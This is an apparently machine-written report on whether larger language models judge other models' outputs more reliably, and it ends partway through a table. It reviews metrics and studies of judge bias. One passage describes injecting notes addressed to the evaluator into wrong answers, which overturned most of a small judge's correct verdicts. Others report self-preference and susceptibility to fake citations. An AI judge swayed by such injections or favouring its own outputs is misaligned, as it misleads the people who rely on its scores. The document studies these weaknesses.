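# Model size and the reliability of AI judges: why a larger model in the same family is not always a better evaluator

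## How judge models work and how their reliability is measured

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores, compares or labels outputs, usually those of other models. Developers use judges to rank systems on benchmarks and to supply rewards when training new ones. Many choose the largest model available as the judge. This report examines whether larger models judge more reliably than smaller ones from the same developer and generation.

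There is some evidence that larger models are better judges. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judging accuracy rose steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually used to measure its size). Other researchers hold that judging is a separate ability from general reasoning. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) found that a smaller model outscored a larger one in the same family on a test of judging bias.

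Judge models exist because open-ended tasks have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads a question with one answer and returns a score. In both formats, a program puts an instruction, the question and the answer or answers into a prompt, the judge writes some text, and the program extracts the verdict from that text.

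A judge model can compare two answers or score a single answer. Suppose two answers explain why the Moon has phases, one by the changing angle between the Sun, Earth and Moon, and the other by the Earth's shadow. A judge comparing them should pick the answer about angles, and a judge scoring the shadow answer alone, from 1 to 10, should give it perhaps a 2. For tasks involving images, the judge also receives the image. Given a street photograph and two captions, one of which mentions a bus that is not there, it should prefer the caption without the bus. For scoring, Lee and colleagues give the judge a question, an image and an answer, and ask for a whole number from 1 to 10. If the question is how many people are sitting at a table, the photograph shows four and the answer is "six", the score should be low, but the judge needs the image to know that the answer is wrong.

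### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a judge reliable may mean that its verdicts are right, that they repeat, or that irrelevant changes leave them alone.

Judging accuracy is how often a judge's verdict matches a trusted label. The label may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an objective check. Since a judge that guesses between two answers is right about half the time, many authors report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected from guessing. A judge that matches 80 of 100 labels where guessing would match 50 has a kappa of 0.6.

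To measure how consistently a judge agrees with itself, researchers send it the same prompt several times and count how often the verdict stays the same. The verdict often changes because language models normally choose their words partly at random, to a degree that the user sets with a parameter called temperature. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of 80 two-part questions, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

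Bias robustness is how reliably a verdict stays the same under changes that should not affect it, such as swapping the order of the two answers. Some benchmarks also count whether the judge reacts to changes that should matter, for instance by lowering its score when a black square replaces the image.

A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another. The table shows made-up verdicts from three judges on four pairs of answers. Each pair has an answer X and an answer Y, and the trusted labels for the four pairs are X, Y, X and Y, in that order. Answer X comes first in the first run and the repeat, and second in the swapped run.

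| Judge | First run | Repeat | Order swapped | Right on first run | Same on repeat | Same after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | X X X X | X X X X | Y Y Y Y | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Judge 2 | X Y X X | Y Y X Y | X X X Y | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Judge 3 | Y X Y Y | Y X Y Y | Y X Y Y | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Judge 1 always picks the answer shown first, so it gives the same verdicts on every run but is no more accurate than chance. Judge 2 is the most accurate, but it makes one mistake per run, on a different pair each time, so its verdicts vary between runs. Judge 3 gives the same verdicts on every run and in either order, but most of them are wrong, perhaps because it rewards a confident tone. In practice, a judge is rarely robust to order without also agreeing with itself, because a verdict that changes between identical runs will also change when someone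 swaps the answers.

Real judges come close to Judge 1. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) separately tested 21 models for agreement with labels, repeatability and bias. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 out of 1, and the strongest bias toward one position. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, its kappa was 0.289, the third lowest. They ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so high repeatability was expected and is weak evidence of quality.

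Judge 3 also has real counterparts. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B to 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967. This study is small and uses answers from a single, very weak model, but a much larger one found a similar pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade student essays from a pool of 2,377, at least three times each. Averaging the repeated scores made a judge more consistent but did not make it as accurate as humans.

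A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between a judge's leniency, which is its general readiness to approve, and its discrimination, which is how well it tells good answers from bad ones, however strict it is. The 12 judges in Sunkavalli's data tracked human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. The choice of judge would therefore matter little for ranking essays but a great deal for deciding which ones reach a pass mark.

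### Turning a bias into a number

A perturbation is a controlled change to the material being judged, made to see whether the verdict responds as it should. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a framework that uses perturbations to test judges for 12 kinds of bias, with a second language model writing many of the altered versions. Its main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. The paper also reports a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge sees the same material again. A robustness rate of 0.85 suggests that the perturbation had a much larger effect on a judge with a consistency rate of 0.99 than on one that changes 14% of its verdicts anyway.

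**Position bias** is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The test is to judge each pair in both orders. Take ten pairs, with ties not allowed, which gives twenty verdicts:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First slot both times | 3 | 6 | 0 |
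| Second slot both times | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 8 |

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and picks the same answer both times for six pairs. Its position consistency is 60% and its flip rate is 40%. Suppose also that it picks the answer shown first in 12 of its 20 verdicts, a share of 0.60. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between that share and 0.5, which here is 0.10. In their data, Qwen 3 8B had a position bias of 0.192. If two of the four flips had favored the first position and two the second, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the position bias would be zero. A judge with a position bias near zero may therefore still flip often, and figures from studies that use different definitions cannot be compared directly.

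A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs, so researchers have to distinguish position bias from noise. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) separately measured how consistent judges were when the same comparison was repeated. From more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges, they concluded that position bias is not due to chance and that it depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. Flips are common when that gap is small. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) required judges to choose between news summaries of equal length and nearly equal content, and the judges flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, and the favoured position changed when the researchers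 moved the article, so the direction of the bias depends partly on the prompt. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when judges were allowed to answer "equal" and assessed the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding.

**Verbosity bias** is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested for it using 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list and added the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. The bias is harder to isolate without a controlled change like this. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before they equalised lengths and 57% afterwards, but a longer summary may also cover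 more of the article, so bias may not explain the whole drop.

**Authority bias** means giving credit to a cited authority regardless of the evidence, and **bandwagon bias** means siding with a reported majority. To test for authority bias, Ye and colleagues attach an invented reference, such as a book citation, to an answer. To test for bandwagon bias, they add a claim to the instruction that, for example, 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Of their six judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had the highest robustness rate against fake authorities, 0.865, and the lowest against fake majorities, 0.610. Its consistency rate on the same kind of material was 0.915, so the fake citations changed about 5 verdicts in 100 beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency, and the fake majorities changed about 30.

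**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Editing an answer cannot change who wrote it, so the usual test has different judges score the same answer. Ye and colleagues divide the score a model gives its own answers by the score other models give them, then subtract one. GPT-4-Turbo gave its own answers 6.98 and other models gave them 6.38, a self-preference of 9.4%. ChatGPT's was −16.6%, meaning it scored its own answers lower than other models did. On this measure, a judge that is lenient towards every model will also seem to favour itself. *CyclicJudge* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating a separate bias for each pairing of judge and judged model. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other model below the panel's average and itself 0.412 points above it, which general leniency cannot explain.

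### What counts as a larger model

A model family is a set of models from one developer and one generation, released in several sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, has six dense models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, 8 of 128 in Qwen3. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. The largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active.

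One model can therefore be larger than another by total parameters but smaller by active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). It has almost four times as many total parameters as the dense 8-billion-parameter model, but less than half as many active ones. The open models that Lee and colleagues tested include a pair of this kind.

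Models of one size may also come in different versions. An instruct version answers directly, while a thinking version writes out a chain of reasoning first. The original Qwen3 models can switch between the two modes. The image-reading family in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) instead has separate Instruct and Thinking models at each size compared in the report, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. A fair test of size has to keep the version constant, since a small thinking model and a large instruct model differ in both size and version. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off in the seven models that had it. Critic models, which are fine-tuned (trained further) specifically to judge, add another variable.

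Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally do not publish the parameter counts of their closed models, and outsiders cannot count the parameters because the weights stay on the companies' servers. Buyers instead see named tiers, such as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at Anthropic or Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite at Google. Prices suggest how the tiers rank by size, but they also reflect demand and margins. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3. Comparing closed tiers can test whether the more expensive model judges better, but not how much of the difference comes from size.

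### General strength as an early stand-in for judge quality

People have chosen judges by their general strength since the first systematic study, but results since then have been mixed. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each opening question in MT-Bench and asked three judges to compare them in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 was consistent in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer three times out of four. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which neither side called a tie, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (81%).

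The study compared three closed models from two companies, so its apparent lesson, to use the strongest model available, concerns general strength and not parameter count. Its position test was also unusually hard because the answers being compared were nearly identical. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the authors noted that this gain might not mean better judgments.

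When Ye and colleagues released the first version of CALM in 2024, they assumed that stronger models make better judges. They chose six capable models as judges because weaker ones might give more random verdicts. This was a reasonable way to reduce noise in a study of bias, but it left them no weak judges to test the assumption on. Even among the six, the newer and stronger model did not always do better. When they rewrote answers in an emotional tone, ChatGPT kept its verdict in 80.4% of cases and GPT-4-Turbo in 65.3%. They warned readers against assuming that the most advanced model will always be the most reliable judge.

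## The case that larger models make better judges

To tell which of two proofs is sound, or which of two summaries matches an article, a judge needs knowledge of the subject and enough reasoning ability to check each answer. Both tend to increase with size within a model family, so larger judges should make fewer mistakes. The strongest version of this view is that a model judges about as well as it solves problems, and that its biases shrink along with its mistakes.

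### How knowing the answer could reduce bias

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* separates judgment errors from judgment biases. An error is a wrong estimate of an answer's quality, due to missing knowledge or weak reasoning. A bias is a shift in the verdict when only something irrelevant to quality changes. In one example, the question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. A judge that picks the wrong answer because that answer begins with "Undoubtedly" shows a bias towards assertive answers.

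A more able judge could make fewer mistakes and be swayed less often by a confident tone. Suppose a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one that sounds more confident. It gives each answer points for apparent correctness, adds one point for the confident tone, and picks the higher total. If the question depends on comparing decimals and the judge cannot do that, the answers tie on correctness and the wrong one wins. If it can, and the correct answer leads by five points, the extra point does not change the verdict. The more able judge still gives credit for confidence, but that credit rarely decides the outcome.

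On this account, a larger judge should have the greatest advantage over a smaller one on questions that only the larger one can solve. It should have little advantage when two answers are almost equally good, because correctness then does little to distinguish them. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that order flips are common when the quality gap is small.

The flip rates that Norman and colleagues measured also support this case. Their judges reversed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench when the answers swapped places, and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. The rates of the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench fell, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two could presumably work out most of the JudgeBench answers, whereas MT-Bench verdicts are more often a matter of taste.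 *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges, although this doesn't show that accuracy causes the stability.

A more direct test is to give a weak judge the answer. Subramanian (2026) did this in *To Jev or Not to Jev* with Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Unaided, Kev-4B picked the correct answer in 66.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Its accuracy rose to 88.0% when GPT-5.6 supplied a short reference answer and Kev-4B only had to check each response against it. Checking for a match is easier than judging, so the gain is not due to the added knowledge alone. But it suggests that the small judge's main limitation was lacking the answer, and that a larger model can supply some of the knowledge a small judge lacks.

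### Accuracy and bias from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* is the most direct study of size and bias in one family. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, has 4,504 test pairs covering 12 biases, all built from answers that human raters had already compared. For biases of style, such as length or an authoritative tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained the feature and the better one lost it. For the other biases, the researchers changed how the answers were presented by swapping their order, adding a claim about majority opinion, or putting a statement of gender or race before the better answer. A second model discarded rewrites that had changed which answer was better. Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the remaining rewrites and found the original preference intact in 97.

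The paper's bias measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR), the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once the bias is present:

BSR = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 pairs correctly at first and got 384 of those wrong afterwards, a BSR of 10.2% (lower is better). BSR counts only verdicts that started out right, which excludes most ordinary mistakes but not noise. As with order flips, random guessing alone would give a rate of about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also changed 291 verdicts from wrong to right, so much of the change in its verdicts was probably not due to bias. If BSR falls as models get larger, part of the fall may therefore occur only because larger models guess less.

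For the scaling study, the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to build two kinds of judge at each size: generative judges, which write out a verdict, and discriminative judges, which only give each answer a score, with the higher score winning. Developers often use discriminative judges as reward models when training other models. In both kinds, accuracy rose with size on the original pairs and on the pairs with injected bias. Agreement with the labels also rose on four general benchmarks, including JudgeBench and RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. BSR fell noticeably with size in the generative judges, while in the discriminative judges it was low at every size and barely changed.

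The researchers had already trained all of these models against bias, which limits what the trend can show. They used GPT-4o to write extra wrong answers with a chosen feature, such as an invented citation. They trained the generative judges on worked examples of bias-aware reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict. At 7 billion parameters, this cut BSR from 26.9% to 10.8%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level. The same procedure without the bias examples cut it only to 20.7%. Discriminative judges of that size had a BSR of 33.3% after ordinary training and 12.2% after bias-aware training.

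The falling BSR of the generative judges may therefore mean that larger models learn more from such training, rather than that they start out less biased. The flat trend for discriminative judges is just as hard to interpret, since the training may have removed most of the bias that size could have reduced. Someone using Qwen2.5 models without this training cannot assume that either pattern will hold.

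The trained judges also seem to overcorrect. The 7-billion-parameter generative judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and on 77.4% after the researchers injected bias, although a misleading cue should make the task harder. A likely reason is that the worse answer had the suspicious feature in much of the training data and in many of the test pairs, so the judge could do better by penalizing that feature. Some of the low BSR may therefore reflect a bias in the opposite direction.

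The accuracy trend is better supported, because training barely changed the 7-billion-parameter generative judge's accuracy on the original pairs (71.8% before). The researchers conclude that size mainly improves accuracy, while their training keeps bias low across sizes. Another of their comparisons also weakens the link between accuracy and robustness. Two discriminative judges built on Llama 3.1 8B, which their developers had trained differently, were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, but their BSRs were 23.3% and 11.4%.

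### More and less expensive models from the same company

Norman and colleagues tested models without extra training. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4o matched 66.7% of JudgeBench labels but had a kappa of only 0.309. Among the newest Anthropic models in each tier, kappa on JudgeBench rose with price, from 0.653 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.782 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Flip rates on the same benchmark fell in the same order, from 16.4% to 8.5% and 2.2%. Haiku 4.5 came out four months before the other two and belongs to an earlier generation, so only Sonnet and Opus can be compared within one family.

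Their data contain five pairs in which both models come from the same company and generation. Each cell gives the more expensive model first. The position-bias figures are for MT-Bench, and lower is better.

| Pair | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 / 0.782 | 0.489 / 0.484 | 0.879 / 0.871 | 0.004 / 0.015 |
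| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | 0.603 / 0.578 | 0.447 / 0.437 | 0.830 / 0.817 | 0.002 / 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 0.606 / 0.372 | 0.457 / 0.376 | 0.879 / 0.798 | 0.083 / 0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 / GPT-4.1-mini | 0.487 / 0.466 | 0.451 / 0.432 | 0.809 / 0.795 | 0.053 / 0.050 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o-mini | 0.309 / 0.325 | 0.451 / 0.396 | 0.745 / 0.622 | 0.045 / 0.047 |

The more expensive model has the higher kappa in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where its raw match rate is about one percentage point below GPT-4o-mini's, a difference too small to mean much on 350 items. Position bias is lower for the more expensive model in only three of the five pairs, and GPT-5.4 has over six times the position bias of GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4 reversed slightly fewer MT-Bench verdicts after a swap (11.4% against 13.7%), so it was more one-sided but no less stable. The Gemini pair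 is not quite a fair comparison, because the researchers allowed Pro a small reasoning budget and Flash none.

These results support the view that larger models are more accurate judges, to the extent that price is a proxy for size. They give much less support to the view that larger models are less biased, and two other findings further complicate the case for larger judges.

The ranking of judges depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters, came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the paper's full table of ranks shows a shift of 15 for this model. One reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, from 0.376 to 0.511, so a small difference moves a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Another is that MT-Bench labels record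 human preference, while JudgeBench labels record objective correctness. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than Qwen 3 8B, with a kappa of 0.283 against 0.289. The two models come from different developers, so this does not contradict a claim about size within a family, but it is a reason to avoid comparing parameter counts across families.

The other complication is that high repeatability does not indicate high quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 but also a position bias of 0.125. Qwen 3 8B showed a similar combination, and although it was the most repeatable judge in the study, it was also one of the smallest and least accurate.

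### Open models tested in 2025

Studies of open models can use known parameter counts. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had judges score single answers from 1 to 5, then counted how many scores changed when only the wording around the answer changed. They listed the scoring guide from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a sample answer worth full marks. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human ratings, reversing the guide changed 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores and 28.6% of Qwen3-32B's. The smaller model's scores shifted by about half a point on average, so most of the changes were of one point.

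The researchers recommend larger models as a way to reduce bias. Across all their tests, Qwen3-32B changed fewer scores than Qwen3-8B in 13 of 18 comparisons, with one tie. Two of the four exceptions involved the full-marks model answer, where a change may be an improvement because adding such an answer generally brought scores closer to human ratings. The clearest exception was a switch to Roman numerals on MT-Bench, which changed 51.9% of the larger model's scores and 40.3% of the smaller one's. The comparisons are fairly good evidence that a larger judge is steadier, but they cover only two sizes in one family. The much larger DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters in total, was less stable than Qwen3-8B in one test, where a random order changed 39.1% of its scores on one set of 320 answers, against 34.4% for Qwen3-8B.

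In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the four parts of RewardBench. Each model judged every pair of responses in both orders, with its reasoning mode off and on. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
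|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 / 83.0 | 44.5 / 46.6 | 47.8 / 48.1 | 51.5 / 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 65.8 / 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 / 96.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 77.1 / 96.1 |

Accuracy rises with size in every column, in both modes. The smallest model scores below chance (50%) on Chat Hard, which contains pairs that differ in subtle ways, and on Safety. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that judging requires a minimum capacity. The smallest model also failed to give a verdict in the required form on up to 7% of items in these two parts, which may explain some of the shortfall. A reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chat Hard by ten points, but the smallest model's by only about one.

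The same table shows that reasoning can sometimes make up for smaller size. On Chat Hard, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning matched the 4-billion-parameter model without it. The smaller model scored almost ten points higher on Reasoning but far lower on Safety. Reasoning also made verdicts more robust. When the order of the answers was swapped, the 4-billion-parameter model was consistent 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without. The researchers ran their bias tests only on that model, so the study cannot show whether larger models are less biased.

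Mahbub and Feng (2026, first released in 2025) compared order sensitivity across model sizes in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons, then judged one another's answers in both orders. The larger models answered more questions correctly, judged more accurately and changed fewer verdicts when the order changed. Most of the five come from different families, so the trend may partly reflect newer designs or better training data.

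The larger models, however, showed more self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 picked itself as the winner in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but it won only 66% according to the answer key. The two smallest models underrated themselves. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, accuracy fell much further for the three larger models than for the small ones. DeepSeek-V3 did worse on those items than either of the Llama 4 models.

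The mechanism behind the view that larger models make better judges can explain part of this. A judge that relies on its own solution will approve answers that match it, even when the solution is wrong. But the judges also reacted to style. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became better at rejecting that answer when it was wrong. Such a small edit should not have affected larger judges if they had stopped depending on surface cues.

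### Judges of late 2026

Subramanian's tests from November 2026 show the same broad ordering among much newer models. The third column covers LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of answers that test whether a judge can tell which one follows an instruction. The last column shows agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a combination that he did not run.

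| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 65.6 | 67.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 84.0 | 84.7 | – |

Opus 5.5 beats Haiku 5.5 by almost 25 points on JudgeBench, but only Opus was reasoning, so the gap overstates the effect of size. Reasoning alone added 18 points to the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It then matched GPT-5.6 running without reasoning, but took about two minutes per verdict on a laptop. On MT-Bench, the three judges that ran without reasoning scored within two points of one another. Both results fit the account that larger models judge better because they are better at finding the right answer, which would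 explain why their advantage is large when there is an answer to find and small when people are stating a preference.

In one test, Subramanian measured robustness more directly by adding a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each pair. The note overturned 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts when the model was not reasoning, compared with 2.3% of Haiku 5.5's and 0.4% of Opus 5.5's. These models differ in company and training as well as size.

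Preference judgments can still depend on size when the task is demanding in other ways. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences in seven languages, including Urdu and Yoruba. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the human choice in 55.5% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 27.8%, while Qwen2.5 72B agreed in 46.2% and Qwen2.5 7B in 31.7%. Each pair comes from a single family and generation, but the study counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong, and the small models failed to give a usable verdict about a quarter of the time. Among usable verdicts, the gap shrinks from 28 points to roughly 19 for Llama and from 14 to roughly 9 for Qwen, and much of what remains is probably a real difference in judgment.

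The strongest models also have little advantage on some tasks. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 workflows in which an AI agent has to call software tools in the right sequence. When the judges had no reference solution, the leading commercial models did only marginally better than the others, and all stayed under a common ceiling. This may be because none of the judges could work out the correct sequence.

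### What to expect from one family at several sizes

If larger models judge better because they know more and reason better, accuracy should rise with size when researchers test one model family with the same version, prompt and reasoning mode throughout. The rise should be largest on items that only the larger models can solve, and order flips and BSR should fall on those items. Giving every judge a reference answer should narrow the gap between sizes, at least among models above the minimum capacity that Jayarao and colleagues describe.

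Some apparent reversals would be weak evidence against this view. Two very small models may both be close to guessing, so that their order is mostly chance. A newer small model may beat an older large one because its developer trained it better. A difference of one or two points on a few hundred items may disappear in a second sample.

If a larger model were clearly less accurate than a smaller one in its family on more than one benchmark, that would contradict the core of the view. If the larger model were more accurate but also more easily swayed, that would refute the claim that bias shrinks along with error, but not the claim about accuracy. This second result would be especially strong evidence on items that both models can solve, because the larger model's bias there could not be explained by its not knowing the answer.

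## The case that judging is a separate ability

A model can often answer a question about an image without looking at it closely. Asked what colour a banana is, it can guess yellow and usually be right. Such guesses do little harm when the model's task is to solve problems, but a judge that relies on them fails at its main task, checking the answer against the image. Lee and colleagues start from this difference and argue that reliable judging is a separate ability from general task performance. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBias, is the most direct test of that view, and it includes several model families in more than one size.

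The researchers use the term compositional bias for a judge's tendency to rely on only some of the question, the image and the answer. In one example, a puzzle asks for the sum of the numbers along a spiral, with the sum restarting from zero after every 5. GPT-5.1 judged an answer of 6, explained as the sum of the 1, 2 and 3 after the last 5, and gave it 10 out of 10. When the researchers replaced the picture with a black image, GPT-5.1 again gave the answer 10 and wrote that the spiral in the image confirmed the order of the numbers.

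In another example, the question was about a budget in a financial report from the early 1970s, which the researchers had replaced with a photograph of elephants. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct identified the image as unrelated but judged that this did not affect the task, although the figures appeared only in the report. One would expect this kind of failure if judging requires more than good perception.

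### How MM-JudgeBias works

Lee and colleagues collected images from 29 benchmarks, including charts, tables, screenshots, medical scans and exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each image. Twelve human reviewers chose the best of the three and rejected it if someone could answer it without the image. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B then wrote the answers to be judged. The resulting benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of nine perturbations.

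The researchers tested 26 models that read both text and images, the newest from late 2025. Each judge writes feedback before giving a score from 1 to 10. It scores every sample twice, once in its original form and once after a perturbation that changes the question or the image but not the answer. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times.

| Group | Test | Change | Average score, all judges |
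|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Text-dominance | Replace the image with a black one | 0.287 |
| Missing evidence | Image-dominance | Delete the question | 0.317 |
| Missing evidence | Response-dominance | Do both | 0.547 |
| Mismatched evidence | Instruction-misalignment | Swap in an unrelated question | 0.976 |
| Mismatched evidence | Image-misalignment | Swap in an unrelated image | 0.516 |
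| Irrelevant change | Detail-description | Add a description of the image to the question | 0.856 |
| Irrelevant change | Unnecessary-image | Add an unrelated image to a text-only question | 0.905 |
| Irrelevant change | Visual-transformation | Rotate, flip or recolour the image | 0.835 |
| Irrelevant change | Texture-insertion | Print the question or a keyword on the image | 0.874 |

When evidence is missing or mismatched, a reliable judge should lower its score. Bias-Deviation (BD) measures how far it does so. If y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change, then

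BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

The denominator is the largest possible fall, since the lowest score is 1. If a judge gives an answer 9, then 3 once the image is black, its BD for that sample is (9 − 3) / (9 − 1) = 0.75. If the score rises, BD is zero. The average leaves out samples that started at 1, because their scores cannot fall.

When the change is irrelevant, the score should stay where it was. Bias-Conformity (BC) measures how closely it does:

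BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Here the denominator is the largest possible change in score in either direction. If the judge gives 9 to the original and 8 after a slight rotation of the image, its BC is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Some of these changes may not be entirely harmless, because flipping an image can make its text hard to read or make an answer about the left-hand side wrong.

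Higher is better on both measures, and a judge's overall score is its average over the nine tests. A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 0 on the five BD tests and 1 on the four BC tests, for an overall score of 0.444. One that chose scores at random would get about 0.30 on BD and 0.53 on BC, or 0.40 overall. The average judge scored 0.679, but on the black-image test it did no better than random scoring. Neither measure accounts for whether the original score was right, so MM-JudgeBias tests robustness to bias, not judging accuracy.

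### Scores by model family

The table below lists every family that Lee and colleagues tested at more than one size or price tier, from smallest to largest. It omits OpenAI's models because no two are versions of the same release. The last two columns count how many times the score rose and fell from one size to the next.

| Family | Sizes or tiers | Overall scores | Rises | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
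| Claude 4.5, no reasoning | Haiku / Sonnet / Opus | 0.706 / 0.747 / 0.815 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5, reasoning | Haiku / Sonnet / Opus | 0.757 / 0.816 / 0.858 | 2 | 0 |
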